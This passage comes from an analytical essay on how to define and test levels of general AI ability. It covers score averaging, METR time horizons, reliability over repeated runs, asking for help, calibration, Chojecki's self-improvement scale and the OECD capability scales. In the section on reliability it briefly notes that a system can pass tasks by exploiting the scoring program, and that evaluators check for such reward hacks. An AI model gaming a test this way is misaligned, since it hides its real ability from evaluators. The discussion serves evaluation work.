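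The size of the drop depends on how zeros are handled. A geometric mean is zero if any score is zero, and GPT-5 scores zero for storing memories, so Fourati replaces zeros with a tiny positive number. This gives GPT-5 a geometric mean of 16%. A number ten times as large would have given about 20%. Fourati finds it encouraging that 24% is close to GPT-5's results on ARC-AGI-2, which were 10% and 18% for two versions. But the similarity may be a coincidence, because a share of puzzles solved and a share of an adult's abilities are on different scales.

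The invented profile has a geometric mean of 77.2 and a harmonic mean of 71.3. Both are in the Competent range, so the choice of average doesn't change its level. Fourati's method matters most when a score is close to zero. He considers the lowest score alone an impractical measure of progress because it changes only when the weakest ability improves. This is less of a problem for a level description, which has to state a pass mark but needn't record every small gain.

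Unequal weights are another possible remedy. Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, argues that a score of zero for storing memories is much worse than a score of zero for speed, because a slow system can still learn from experience, while a fast one that retains nothing has to start again every time. The argument is convincing, but his illustrative weights don't solve the problem. He gives 14% to reasoning, 7% to storing memories and 6% to speed. A complete failure to store memories then lowers the total score by seven points, compared with ten under equal weights. His weights also raise GPT-5's total score from 57% to about 64%.

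Besides weights, Reynolds proposes separate tests of whether abilities last. He also wants developers to publish the equal-weight score beside the reweighted one, with the range of results that other defensible weights would give. But his example still shows that essential abilities have to be compulsory rather than weighted, because a system can always make up lost points elsewhere.

### Two abilities that should be compulsory

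Learning a new task is the strongest candidate for a required task because, as Morris and colleagues argue, no developer can prepare a system for every job in advance. It seems hard to call a system general if it can do only the kinds of task its developers expected. Every level above Emerging should require it, but Emerging need not, since that level is meant for systems that are still uneven and limited.

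A test could teach the system an invented filing procedure on Monday and ask it to file some documents on Wednesday, without access to Monday's conversation. Testing only on Monday would miss the kind of drop Reynolds describes, in which a model scores 70% on reasoning problems but only 30% on similar ones after the session has closed and a day has passed.

Whether the system may keep notes is harder to decide. Allowing them seems right for a behavioural description if ordinary users would have the same feature, since office workers also write things down. But Hendrycks and his co-authors warn that relying on a long context window stops working when a job involves days or weeks of accumulated material. The test should therefore include enough procedures, over a long enough period, to show whether the notes still help.

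Knowing when to ask for help should also be compulsory. An AI-run shop in San Francisco fell behind on rent, approved staff leave indiscriminately, and lost $62,000 in its first four months, according to 虎嗅网's *GPT-6能力显著提升但业界仍未就AGI达成共识* (2026), an article on a Chinese technology news site. The article attributes these problems to poor judgement. Asking the owner about the rent might not have made the shop profitable, but it would have given somebody a chance to step in.

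A test has to penalise unnecessary questions too, or a system could pass by asking about everything. An evaluator might prepare 20 jobs, leave something essential out of ten of them, and require the system to ask about at least nine of the incomplete jobs and at most one of the complete ones.

One objection is that this measures what a system tends to do, which may differ from what it can do. A developer could set up a capable model to ask fewer questions because customers find them annoying. Burnell and colleagues rightly distinguish such tendencies from cognitive abilities. But the shop would have had the same trouble with its rent whether the system missed the problem or noticed it and went ahead. The description should apply to the system as set up for the test, and a developer who changes the settings can have it tested again.

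Requiring a system to ask people for help is still reasonable at the upper levels, although the questions would be about different things. A system that writes better contracts than any lawyer still has to ask whether the baker is willing to rent the ovens to a competitor.

Making learning and metacognition compulsory can change a system's level even if its scores stay the same. Under a rule that nine of ten abilities must reach the bar, including these two, the system in the invented profile is Competent if its score of 30 is in perception but Emerging if it is in metacognition.

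### Whether to publish a level or only a profile

Some researchers prefer not to rely on a single result. In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks and his co-authors warn that a system could score 90% while unable to store any long-term memories, and they recommend publishing its profile of abilities as well as its total score. Morris and colleagues want each AI model's documentation to show how its level varies between tasks. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel give no overall grade. For example, they rate AlphaGo separately on autonomy (3), its effect on its surroundings (1), the complexity of its goals (2) and generality (1).

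A single level doesn't show where a system is strong or weak. Two systems at the Competent level may have opposite weaknesses, and a radiology department would care a great deal which one struggles with images. The combination of strengths also matters for safety. Morris and colleagues point out that a system that becomes good at chemical engineering before it becomes good at ethical reasoning may be dangerous.

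But a contract has to specify whether a licence continues, and a regulator has to decide whether a rule applies. Ten percentiles don't settle either question. If nobody publishes a rule for combining them, each official will have to invent one, and a developer won't know in advance what standard it has to meet.

A poor threshold can be very easy to check. According to *A Definition of AGI*, OpenAI and Microsoft reportedly considered defining AGI as an AI that can generate $100 billion in profit. An accountant could probably verify the profit, but a product can make billions without being generally intelligent, as the iPhone has. The companies' later contract relies on fixed dates, which are even easier to check but have nothing to do with capability.

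An assessment can report both the level and the profile of ten percentiles. Anyone with the profile and the coverage rule can work out the level, or recalculate it under a rule they prefer, but they can't recover the percentiles from the word "Competent". A contract could also set conditions for particular abilities, such as at least the 90th percentile for reasoning and the 50th for learning, without mentioning a level.

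This is much more than Brockman and Huang provided when they announced AGI in September 2026. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) notes that neither specified a definition, a test or a threshold.

The remaining drawback is that people will repeat the level and leave out the profile, just as they can quote GPT-5's 57% without mentioning its score of zero for storing memories. Evaluators can't prevent this, but they can include the worst result in the placement itself, as in "Competent under the nine-of-ten rule; weakest in perception (30th percentile)".

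## Behaviours that separate the middle levels from the upper ones

An employer who reads the rating "Competent under the nine-of-ten rule; weakest in perception" learns where to be careful, but not what the system would do with a week and a vague instruction. An observer could find out by watching how long a task the system can finish, how often it succeeds when it tries again, how much help it needs, and whether it can find problems as well as solve them. Over a longer period, the observer could also see whether the system keeps the skills it learns, asks when it should, and produces results that are new to experts.

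### Length of task

Long tasks are hard partly because an early mistake can spoil everything that follows. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, introduced the time horizon in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) to measure how long a task a model can complete. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task it completes in half of its attempts, where length is the time a human expert needs. The model is usually several times faster than the expert.

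METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to do the tasks, and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. Two people who need two hours and eight hours therefore give a task length of four hours. The model attempts each task several times, and METR fits a curve to the results. In a post on its modelling choices, METR (2026) gives a formula equivalent to

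success rate = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^β)

where *t* is the length of the task, *h* is the model's 50% horizon, and β controls how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. Solving for *t* gives the length at which the model succeeds with probability *p*:

t = h × (1/p − 1)^(1/β)

At 50%, the bracket equals 1, so *t* is simply *h*. At 80%, the bracket equals 1/4, so the answer also depends on β.

This is why the two horizons can be so far apart. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* lists METR's time horizons for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, as about 12 hours at 50% and 70 minutes at 80%. Those figures imply a β of about 0.6, which makes the curve very shallow. The model's predicted success rate is 81% on a one-hour task, 66% on a four-hour task and 30% on a 48-hour task. If β were 1.2 and the 50% horizon stayed the same, the 80% horizon would be almost four hours.

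Measured progress also depends on the success rate used. GPT-5.2, from December 2025, has a horizon of about 5.9 hours at 50% success and 66 minutes at 80%. Opus 4.6 has twice the 50% horizon but almost the same 80% horizon.

Part of the gap between the 50% and 80% horizons comes from the formula used to fit the curve. METR took the results for Opus 4.6, changed every failure on a task shorter than 15 minutes into a success, and fitted the curve again. The 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the altered results were strictly better, and the 80% horizon nearly doubled to more than two hours. The formula gives a strong model almost no chance of failing an easy task, so a few such failures flatten the whole curve.

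In May 2026 METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. To find the upper limit of a model's ability, METR needs tasks that the model fails, and it was running out of them. Only 31 of the 228 tasks in the current set, announced in January (METR, 2026), take people eight hours or longer, and none takes more than 30 hours. The 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 already ran from 5.3 to 60.6 hours, and the estimate dropped from 12 hours to about seven when METR left out the publicly available tasks.

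The task lengths are also uncertain. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) writes that METR, where she works, has to guess the human time for long tasks more often than it can measure it. METR's analysis suggests that about 80% of these estimates are within a factor of four of the true length, so a task listed at eight hours could take two hours or 32.

METR has since changed its tests. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presented an update on 20 November. The update adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises reporting by MIT Technology Review.

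A time horizon also applies only to the kind of work tested. In a note on the measure's limitations, METR (2026) reports that horizons for mathematics are fairly similar to those for software, but horizons for using a computer by looking at the screen are 40 to 100 times shorter. It puts Claude 4.5 Sonnet's horizon for making coffee in the real world at about two minutes. A level description that requires "tasks of eight hours" therefore has to specify the kind of work.

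A scale that added a level for each tenfold increase in time horizon would have very uneven steps. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, refitted the data with a more flexible curve and found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI systems. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

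Being able to finish long tasks doesn't by itself put a system at the 99th percentile. An ordinary accountant can spend three weeks on an audit, while one of the best chess players in the world can find a brilliant move in ten seconds. It seems reasonable to expect a middle-level system to finish coherent jobs of up to about a working day, and an upper-level system to finish projects of several weeks, provided the quality also meets the level's percentile. A series of short jobs doesn't count as a long project. METR would treat 1,000 separate one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done 1,000 times, because a thousand people could split them. In a real project of that length, each repair may reveal a new problem that makes sense only to somebody who remembers the earlier repairs.

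### Reliability over repeated runs

A 50% success rate could mean that a system always passes half the tasks, or that it passes every task half the time. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, METR found that GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at about a third, and had mixed results on the rest.

Suppose each attempt at a task in the mixed group has a 50% chance of success, and the system tries every task six times. It would succeed at least once on 66% of all the tasks and every time on 34%. A developer could report 66%, 50% or 34% from the same runs by counting the best attempt, the average or the worst.

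All three figures are useful. If a program can check the answer instantly, a user can keep one good attempt and discard the others. Someone who sends the output straight to customers needs to know how often every attempt is right. Retrying doesn't help with the one-third of tasks that the system always fails.

If an office gives a system 20 jobs a day, 80% reliability means about four failures a day, which is tolerable only if somebody checks everything. At 99%, the system would fail about once a week, and occasional checks would be enough. This difference could serve as an observable boundary between the levels, with middle-level systems succeeding in at least 80% of runs under human review and upper-level systems succeeding in at least 99% with only occasional checks.

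Requiring perfection would be unfair. METR mentions research suggesting that people fail at trivial tasks in 0.5% to 1% of attempts.

Testing for 99% on long tasks is currently out of reach, though. Even if a system passed all 31 of METR's tasks of eight hours or more, with one attempt at each, this would show with 95% confidence only that its success rate was above about 91%:

0.05^(1/31) ≈ 0.908

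Showing a 99% success rate would take 299 tasks without a single failure. Extending METR's curve can't replace this testing, because the result depends almost entirely on the curve's assumed shape. For Opus 4.6, the formula gives a 99% horizon of about 20 seconds. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons because it would need many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken tasks could distort the result.

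A system can also pass a task repeatedly without doing the work, for example by exploiting the scoring program. METR's reviewers look for these reward hacks. A system that cheated the same way on every run would look perfectly reliable, so a reliability test has to check how the system passed.

### Help from people

OpenAI distinguishes an "automated research intern" from an "automated researcher", and Anthropic grades how far AI has automated the company's own research. Both companies rate themselves. Job titles give only a rough idea of how much supervision a system needs, since an intern may need hourly instructions or may run the laboratory alone, so a level description has to state how much help the system gets.

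OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that the share of research tasks its agents complete on their own rose between March and October from 23% to 46% for tasks that need two to four hours of human work, and from 13% to 35% for tasks that need four to eight hours.

The agents' success rate varied widely with the type of work. It was 79% for monitoring training runs, 35% for launching them, and 25% for writing the code that runs finished models. If a team's work consisted of 80 monitoring tasks and 20 of these coding tasks, the agents would complete about 68% of it alone. If the numbers were reversed, they would complete about 36%. A company could therefore report rapid automation just by counting more monitoring tasks.

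Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* uses figures like these to argue that METR's chart greatly overestimates what AI can do in real research. OpenAI's data partly support this. In October, its agents still succeeded less than 50% of the time on tasks of two to four hours, whereas Opus 4.6, an older model from another company, had a 50% horizon of 12 hours on METR's benchmark. The two measurements use different models, tasks and scoring, so the size of the gap means little. But part of the gap is probably real, because METR's tasks are self-contained and have clear instructions, while research tasks often don't.

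Outside checks on such claims are possible but incomplete. METR spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its staff. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR concluded in November that the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI use. Staff told METR that progress still came mainly from AI-assisted research rather than fully autonomous contributions.

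The study shows that self-ratings can be badly misleading. In informal polls, Anthropic's employees estimated that the latest model let them work up to 12 times faster. METR treated these answers as very weak evidence, because people had put little effort into them and a faster individual doesn't make the whole company equally fast. But readers have to trust METR's own judgement too, because Anthropic removed from the public version most of the evidence that METR had found most useful.

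A clear threshold doesn't solve this problem. Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, reports that Anthropic has set its own threshold at the point where AI speeds up research enough to make two years of progress in one. That threshold is in the middle of METR's range, so the evidence doesn't show whether Anthropic has crossed it.

For a single system, an observer can log every intervention, including who started it, how long it took and why it was necessary. Correcting the system's mistake counts as help, but answering a question about the client's preferences doesn't, because an excellent human contractor would need the same answer. Approvals that the company requires of every system don't count either, since they concern permission, which the Levels of AGI scale covers separately in its autonomy table.

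Evaluators can use such a log to check whether a system "needs little help". A middle-level system might need a person to divide a week's project into day-long pieces and correct some of them. An upper-level system would do the whole project, and people would only set its goals and permissions and review the final result. The log should include time spent preparing the instructions, because somebody who writes a ten-page plan has already done much of the work.

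### Finding the problem

An evaluator can set the invoice task from the earlier example in three ways. In the easiest version, the evaluator tells the system which file contains the fault. In a harder one, the evaluator passes on only the customer's complaint that some invoices are wrong. In the hardest, the evaluator gives the system a month of accounts and asks it to prepare them for the auditor, without mentioning that anything is wrong.

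Most benchmarks resemble the easier versions. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, notes that they use well-defined tasks with easily verified results, while in real workplaces it is sometimes unclear what needs doing, and goals may change during a project. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, makes a related criticism of the time horizon, quoting METR's acknowledgement that automatic scoring makes tasks less open-ended and reduces the need for sensible value judgements.

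METR's November update includes some tasks that need judgement. Newsroom America reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of them useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. The first result is more relevant here because designing an evaluation means deciding what is worth finding out. It suggests that the models of late 2026 are much weaker at choosing a problem than at solving one already specified.

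The result would be more informative if the judges also rated human proposals in the same way, without knowing who wrote each one. Researchers reject many of their colleagues' ideas too. If they found one in 20 human designs useful, a system with no useful designs in ten might be no worse than a person, but a system with none in 200 clearly would be.

Planted faults are easier to score, but they reward a system for flagging everything that might be wrong. Suppose the accounts contain five planted faults and the system lists 60 suspicious entries, including all five. The bookkeeper still has to sort the faults from 55 false alarms. The description should therefore limit both misses and false alarms, for example by requiring the system to find at least four of the five faults with no more than two false alarms.

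A very good system may also find a real fault that nobody planted, which a simple scoring program would count as a false alarm. At the upper levels, this could happen often enough that someone would have to check every finding that doesn't match a planted fault.

A middle-level system would trace the complaint to its cause without being told where to look, while an upper-level system would notice the fault without a complaint and tell the firm which of several faults to deal with first.

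### Learning a skill and keeping it

The filing test, which teaches a procedure on Monday and checks it on Wednesday, shows only whether a skill lasts two days. A longer test can show how the skill fades. Chojecki (2025), in *An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI*, proposes measuring performance after several intervals and fitting a curve:

q(Δ) = q₀ × e^(−λΔ)

Here q₀ is the score straight after learning, Δ is the number of days since then, and λ is the rate of forgetting. The half-life, the time it takes the score to fall by half, is ln 2 / λ. In Reynolds' example, a model drops from 70% to 30% after one day. That gives a λ of 0.85 and a half-life of about 20 hours.

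Half-lives are easy to compare, but they assume a curve that suits human forgetting better than an AI system's. A system that saves the filing procedure in a notes file may remember it perfectly for months, then lose all of it when somebody clears the folder. No single half-life describes such a sudden loss well. It makes more sense to report the score at each interval, such as after one day, one week and one month.

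Chojecki's score for memory also depends on the shortest half-life the tester will accept. A system that exactly meets this minimum gets 0.37 for retention, and one with double the minimum gets 0.61. A system with a half-life of 30 days would therefore get 0.61 from a tester who requires 15 days and 0.37 from one who requires 30. The tester then combines retention with how well the system retrieves facts.

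There is little evidence about current systems. Forrester's analysts concede that GPT-6 Astra's learning lasts only for a session. If they are right, the model would fail even the Wednesday test unless it could keep notes.

An upper-level system should at least remember a procedure. After a week, the tester could change one rule, such as filing contracts by expiry date instead of signature date, and see whether the system applies the new rule without losing the others. The tester could also move the system to a different office with a similar procedure. A middle-level system would keep the skill for a month and follow corrections, while an upper-level one would get better with practice and adapt the skill to the new office after very few examples. In each case, the tester should also give the final test to a fresh copy of the system, because it might manage the task without any training.

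### Knowing when to ask

Some tests of tool use already penalise unnecessary actions, much as the 20-job test penalises unnecessary questions. *Defining AI Agents* describes MultiCAT-Bench, which counts a response as correct if the task required no tool and the system didn't use one. An evaluator could count asking a person a question as using a tool.

Asking is only half of knowing one's limits. A system should also be able to say how likely it is to be right. Chojecki proposes scoring this with the Brier score, which squares the difference between the stated probability and the outcome, counting a true statement as 1 and a false one as 0. Lower is better. The system's result is then

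1 − (system's average Brier score / reference predictor's average Brier score)

Suppose the reference predictor always says 50%, so its Brier score is 0.25. A system that is right 90% of the time, and says it is 90% sure every time, has an average of

0.9 × 0.1² + 0.1 × 0.9² = 0.09

and a result of 0.64. Now suppose another system is also right 90% of the time but always claims to be 99% sure. It makes ten times as many mistakes as its confidence implies, and its result is still 0.61.

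The measure also rewards accuracy, so it is poor at exposing overconfidence. A system that knew nothing and honestly gave every statement a 50% chance of being true would score zero. A better test for a level description would be to collect 300 statements that the system calls 99% certain and count how many are false. About three should be false if that certainty is justified, so 30 would indicate overconfidence.

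An evaluator who looks only at finished work could easily miss failures to ask, like those OpenAI saw before it halted the release of GPT-6.1 Astra.

A middle-level system should notice when information is missing and ask for it before acting. An upper-level system should also recognise when an instruction is complete but probably mistaken, such as a request to pay an invoice that the firm has already paid. Its stated confidence should roughly match how often it is right, including on difficult questions whose answers few people could check.

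### Results that are new to experts

The definitions of Expert and Exceptional don't require a system to discover anything, but many people expect discoveries at the upper levels. To check a discovery, somebody has to establish whether the result is correct, whether it is new, and how much of the work the system did.

Correctness is easiest to establish in mathematics, where Lean, a computer program for checking proofs, accepts a proof only if every step follows from what came before. In November 2026, thezvi wrote in the weekly newsletter *AI #196* that Claude and Levent Alpoge had proved the Riemann Hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 that bears on how the prime numbers are distributed. According to the newsletter, Anthropic has used Claude to shorten the Lean proof from 17.4 million lines to 76,000.

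A claim this large needs better support than a newsletter. But if Lean accepts the proof, mathematicians needn't read all 76,000 lines to check it. They need to confirm that the formal statement is the Riemann Hypothesis and that the proof adds no assumptions. Several people could do this independently, including some who distrust Anthropic.

Lean can't show who had the ideas. The newsletter credits a person alongside Claude, and Rodriguez writes that AI "helped settle" a mathematical problem that had been open for 87 years. "Helped" could mean supplying the central argument or checking some awkward cases. To support a claim that an AI has reached a given level, the developer should publish the instructions and conversations that led to the result, so that outsiders can judge the AI's contribution.

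The number of problems the system tried also matters. If it attempts 5,000 open problems and solves three, those solutions may be excellent, but it will probably fail on a new problem that someone brings to it. Outside experts could estimate its success rate by choosing 20 problems in advance and recording every attempt. A middle-level system might use known methods to solve problems that are new to it, while an upper-level one would solve some that specialists had tried without success.

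Results in other fields take longer to check. A new drug needs trials, and it might take ten years to show that a proposed tax reform was mistaken. Novelty is also hard to confirm, because a system may have found its result in an obscure paper that the reviewers never read. An evaluator who accepted only results that can be checked quickly would favour mathematics and programming, the fields in which AI systems are already strongest.

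Even a confirmed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis would not establish a general system's level, because it is only one task. In the same month, METR's staff found that none of the evaluations designed by models were useful. With performance this uneven, an evaluator who looked at only one of the two results would get the level badly wrong.

### The gates of the "Kardashev-style" scale

Chojecki's scale, the source of the memory and confidence tests above, sets numerical thresholds for whole levels. Its name comes from the astronomer Nikolai Kardashev, who ranked civilisations by how much energy they could use. The levels run from AAI-0 (fixed automation) to AAI-5 (superintelligence), where AAI stands for "autonomous AI".

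| Level | Self-improvement | Some of the other gates |
|---|---|---|
| AAI-2: Self-improving AI | improves for at least 7 days in a row in at least one domain | keeps at least 80% of its score for 7 days while software and interfaces change, without human repairs |
| AAI-3: "Baby AGI" | improves at a set minimum rate in several domains | remembers a project for at least 30 days; scores 0.7 out of 1 for planning; finds and installs a new tool |
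| AAI-4: Full AGI | keeps up that rate across domains | matches human professionals in all families of tasks; scores 0.9 for planning |

Many of these gates are easier to check than anything in the Levels of AGI scale. To pass the new-tool gate, a system has to find and install a tool by itself and improve on tasks that need it. The tester then disables the tool, and the improvement has to disappear. A frozen copy of the system takes the same tests, so the system gets no credit for changes that would have happened anyway. In Chojecki's example, a system's score rises from 0.78 to 0.84 while the frozen copy's rises from 0.78 to 0.80, so the improvement counts as 0.04.

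The numbers are harder to defend. Chojecki calls them defaults that each domain may tighten over time, and his experiments with the scale use synthetic data. Seven days may be a sensible test period for software that changes every week, but it would be far too short for a system that does annual accounts. One gate for AAI-5 requires a system to beat teams of experts in at least 95% of task families and in every one. Chojecki notes that the stricter condition makes the 95% threshold redundant, but he keeps the threshold as a reminder.

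Even an exact score depends on the tester's choices. Each ability has a lower anchor, worth 0, and an upper anchor, worth 1. If a system's raw planning result is 0.6 and the anchors are 0.2 and 0.7, its score is

(0.6 − 0.2) / (0.7 − 0.2) = 0.8

and it passes the planning gate for AAI-3. With an upper anchor of 1.0, the score is 0.5 and it fails. Chojecki wants testers to publish the anchors and keep them fixed for a period, which prevents changes after the results but doesn't show which anchors are right. For that, somebody would have to find out which scores go with success in actual work. If systems above 0.7 finished most month-long projects and systems below it rarely did, the number would mean something.

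A bigger question is whether the definition should include self-improvement. One argument for including it is that jobs and software change, so a system that can't adapt will gradually lose its usefulness, and a test on one day won't reveal this. Chojecki also wants a scale based on what systems can keep doing in open-ended settings.

But adapting isn't enough to pass the gates from AAI-2 upwards. A system must also revise its own model, policy or way of working. The overall index is a geometric mean, so a zero for self-revision makes the whole index zero. A system that matched the best professionals in every field would therefore get an index of zero if its developer had locked it for safety reasons so that it couldn't change itself. It could rise no higher than AAI-1, the level for simple agents, and unlocking it would raise its level without making it better at any task.

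The requirement to keep improving also becomes impossible to meet near the top of the scale, because the index can't exceed 1. A system at 0.9 that must gain 0.01 for each unit of resources it uses can do so for at most ten units. Chojecki recognises that gains shrink near the ceiling and offers a rescaled version, but keeps the original definition for the level gates.

A capability level should describe what a system can do now, not how fast it is improving. A first-year medical student may be learning faster than a surgeon, but patients would still choose the surgeon. The definition of general ability should therefore still include learning new skills during use, since people do this without redesigning their brains, but self-improvement is better reported separately, as autonomy is on the Levels of AGI scale. Separate reporting would also be useful to safety teams, who may care more about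 the rate of improvement than the level.

Chojecki also presents a theorem that an AAI-3 system will become superintelligent after a finite amount of effort. It assumes that every ability below its threshold keeps rising at some minimum rate, and that the system's lead over human experts does too. The conclusion follows almost directly from these assumptions, because anything that rises at a minimum rate eventually reaches a finite target. Whether real systems meet the assumptions is an empirical question, and METR's finding about Anthropic doesn't resolve it because people there still direct the research.

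Chojecki's own papers also describe the levels differently. The earlier paper requires AAI-4 to match human professionals and reserves superintelligence for AAI-5, whereas *The Geometry of Benchmarks* (Chojecki, 2025) describes AAI-4 as sustained self-improvement across varied tests and compares it to "superintelligent" performance. The later paper states that it analysed no data, so it doesn't supply the missing evidence for the gates.

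### Behaviours by level

The following table synthesises the evidence above. Its thresholds are proposals that nobody has tested as a set. It combines Competent with Expert, and Exceptional with Superhuman, because current evidence is too weak to separate the levels in each pair by behaviour. Separating them still requires a comparison with people. Length, reliability and mathematical results have usable tests today, within limits. Companies can measure help from their own records, but outsiders have only partial access to these. Tests of finding problems have barely begun. Some tests of learning and asking have been designed, but Burnell and colleagues found large gaps in the available tests.

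| Behaviour | Middle levels | Upper levels | Tests today |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of task | finishes coherent jobs of up to a working day | finishes projects of several weeks | yes for software; METR called results above 16 hours unreliable on its earlier tasks |
| Reliability | succeeds in at least 80% of runs, with a person reviewing each result | succeeds in at least 99% of runs, with occasional checks | yes at 50% and 80%; too few long tasks for 99% |
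| Help | needs a person to divide up the project and correct some of the work | needs people only for goals, permissions and final review | company records, mostly self-rated |
| Finding the problem | gets from a complaint to its cause | notices faults without a complaint and ranks them by importance | a few early tests of judgement |
| Learning | keeps a taught skill for a month and follows corrections | improves with practice and adapts the skill to a new setting | designs, but no established test |
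| Asking | asks when something essential is missing, and rarely otherwise | also questions instructions that are probably mistaken; is right as often as it claims | designs, but no established test |
| New results | solves unfamiliar problems by known methods | solves problems, chosen in advance, that defeated specialists | yes for formal mathematics; slower expert review elsewhere |

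## Writing level descriptions that different raters apply alike

Two raters who watch the same week of a system's work can place it at different levels because they interpret the level description differently. In the table above, an upper-level system "needs people only for goals, permissions and final review". Suppose a system preparing a firm's accounts asks the owner whether a payment of £9,000 was for repairs or for an extension. One rater thinks any good accountant would have to ask this, and places the system at the upper levels. Another counts the owner's answer as help with the work, and places the system in the middle.

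### The OECD's nine scales

The OECD's AI Capability Indicators, released in beta on 3 June 2025, give the fullest descriptions of AI levels in ordinary prose. Six of the nine scales cover mental and social abilities, namely language, creativity, problem solving, social interaction, metacognition, and memory together with learning. The other three cover vision, handling objects and the intelligence of robots. Each scale has five levels, from problems that AI has already solved to performance that simulates every aspect of the human ability.

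The OECD's *Constructing a framework to measure AI capabilities* explains how a core group of 30 computer scientists, psychologists and assessment experts developed the scales. The work took five years and ended with a review by 25 researchers in late 2024. The OECD suggests that level 5 on all nine scales could serve as a benchmark for human-level general intelligence, so the wording of level 5 in effect defines AGI.

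As of November 2024, the experts rated the most advanced language models at about level 3 for language and ChatGPT 4o at level 2 for social interaction. These ratings describe the systems of that time, not current ones. The OECD planned a first update for the beginning of 2026 and, in the same report, promised a first full version once it had feedback from stakeholders and a systematic way to update the scales. *The OECD AI exposure measure* (OECD, 2026) already uses the nine scales to estimate how close AI is to the abilities each occupation requires, so a vague level description can affect a forecast about somebody's job.

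### Which phrases an observer can check

The table sorts phrases from two of the OECD scales by whether they give an observer something to check.

| Scale and level | Something to check | Words that only intensify |
|---|---|---|
| Problem solving, 3 | solves a problem stated in everyday words, like those on standardised tests | "advanced contextual understanding" |
| Problem solving, 4 | finds the problem in a social setting and develops an approach to it | "effective interaction" |
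| Problem solving, 5 | finds and solves problems that need methods from several fields | "deeply understanding emotions" |
| Social interaction, 3 | takes turns with others at a road junction | "more sophisticated", "deeper awareness" |
| Social interaction, 4 | attracts a waiter's attention; decides when to interrupt a group | "highly natural", "highly versatile" |
| Social interaction, 5 | describes a scene from somebody else's viewpoint; learns new social norms | "seamlessly", "profound", "flawless" |

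The clearest boundary in the table is between levels 3 and 4 of problem solving, where the system has to find the problem instead of being told what it is. Setting the earlier invoice task with and without the customer's complaint would test this.

Levels 4 and 5 are harder to separate because the system finds the problem at both. At level 5 the problem also needs methods from several fields. Renting out a bakery's ovens, for example, involves contract law, insurance and food hygiene. One rater might count these as three fields, while another might see them all as a commercial lawyer's ordinary work.

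On the social scale, much of the difference between the upper levels is in the adjectives. Communication is "nuanced" at level 4 and "profound and nuanced" at level 5. Memory is "structured" at level 4 and "unlimited" at level 5. No test could confirm unlimited memory, because a system that remembers 10,000 conversations might forget the next one. The example tasks don't clearly get harder either. Most children can do the level 5 task of describing what someone across the table sees, but many adults fail at the lower-level task of catching a waiter's eye.

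Some phrases describe how a system works inside. For example, at level 4 of the language scale, developers can release major versions "without significant architectural changes". An observer can't tell from the system's letters whether that is true, and this requirement could put two systems that write identical letters at different levels.

The levels also combine several abilities that may not improve together. The OECD found that language models accept problems in everyday language, a level 3 skill, but are closer to level 1 in the kinds of problem they can handle. ChatGPT 4o and Sony's robot dog AIBO are both at level 2 for social interaction, though their strengths are almost opposite. ChatGPT has a strong social memory but no body, while AIBO has a body but is weaker at solving social problems.

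The OECD experts' own text on creativity supports rating a language model at either level 2, which requires novel products, or level 3, which requires surprising ones. The OECD first says that novelty and surprise are apparent in recent foundation models, which are large general-purpose models, but then says that most generative systems struggle to produce surprising outputs.

The OECD says that standard benchmarks often exist for the middle levels, but that higher levels cover abilities that are new or that nobody has evaluated, so experts supplied estimates without solid measurements. It also acknowledges that some scales compare AI with average people and others with experts. It planned a workshop in 2026 to choose levels that need new tests, with development to begin in 2027. The reviewers assessed whether the framework was comprehensive and whether individual scales were sound. That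 is useful, but a reviewer can approve a description that other readers understand differently. Checking for such differences requires several people to apply the description to the same cases.

### Rating the task instead of the system

Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) ran such a trial in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*. In their method, ADeLe, raters judge how demanding a task is without considering the system being evaluated. A rater reads a question and decides, for instance, how much logical reasoning it requires. A system's level then depends on which questions it gets right.

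There are 18 scales of demand. Eleven cover abilities such as attention, logical reasoning and understanding other minds, and five cover knowledge. The other two measure how unusual a task is and how long it takes. Each scale runs from 0 to "5+", and every level has a short description and three example tasks.

The attention scale shows why level descriptions need examples. Level 2 is described as needing "some attention" and level 3 "moderate attention", phrases too vague to separate the levels on their own. The level 2 example is to find who is wearing glasses in a posed graduation photograph, with two rows of five students facing the camera. The level 3 example is to find everyone wearing glasses at a barbecue, where 15 people are sitting, standing and talking to each other. A rater can compare a new task with these two examples. Zhou and colleagues report that the examples helped both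 people and AI models give good ratings.

A longer example doesn't necessarily describe a higher level, because adding more of the same work lowers a system's success rate without making any step harder. For example, a system that gets 98% of simple additions right will get ten in a row right only about 82% of the time. Zhou and colleagues put length on its own scale for this reason.

They also gave the levels a common meaning across scales. As a rule of thumb, one person in 10 could do a level 2 task, one in 100 a level 3 task, and one in 1,000 a level 4 task. The rule came partly from statistics on education, so it makes most sense for the knowledge scales. For understanding other minds, they suggest that the Sally-Anne test may be at level 4. In this test, Sally leaves a marble in a basket, Anne moves it to a box while Sally is away, and the person being tested has to say where Sally will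 look for it. Most children pass by the age of about five, so either the level is too high or the rule doesn't hold for that scale.

### From task levels to an ability

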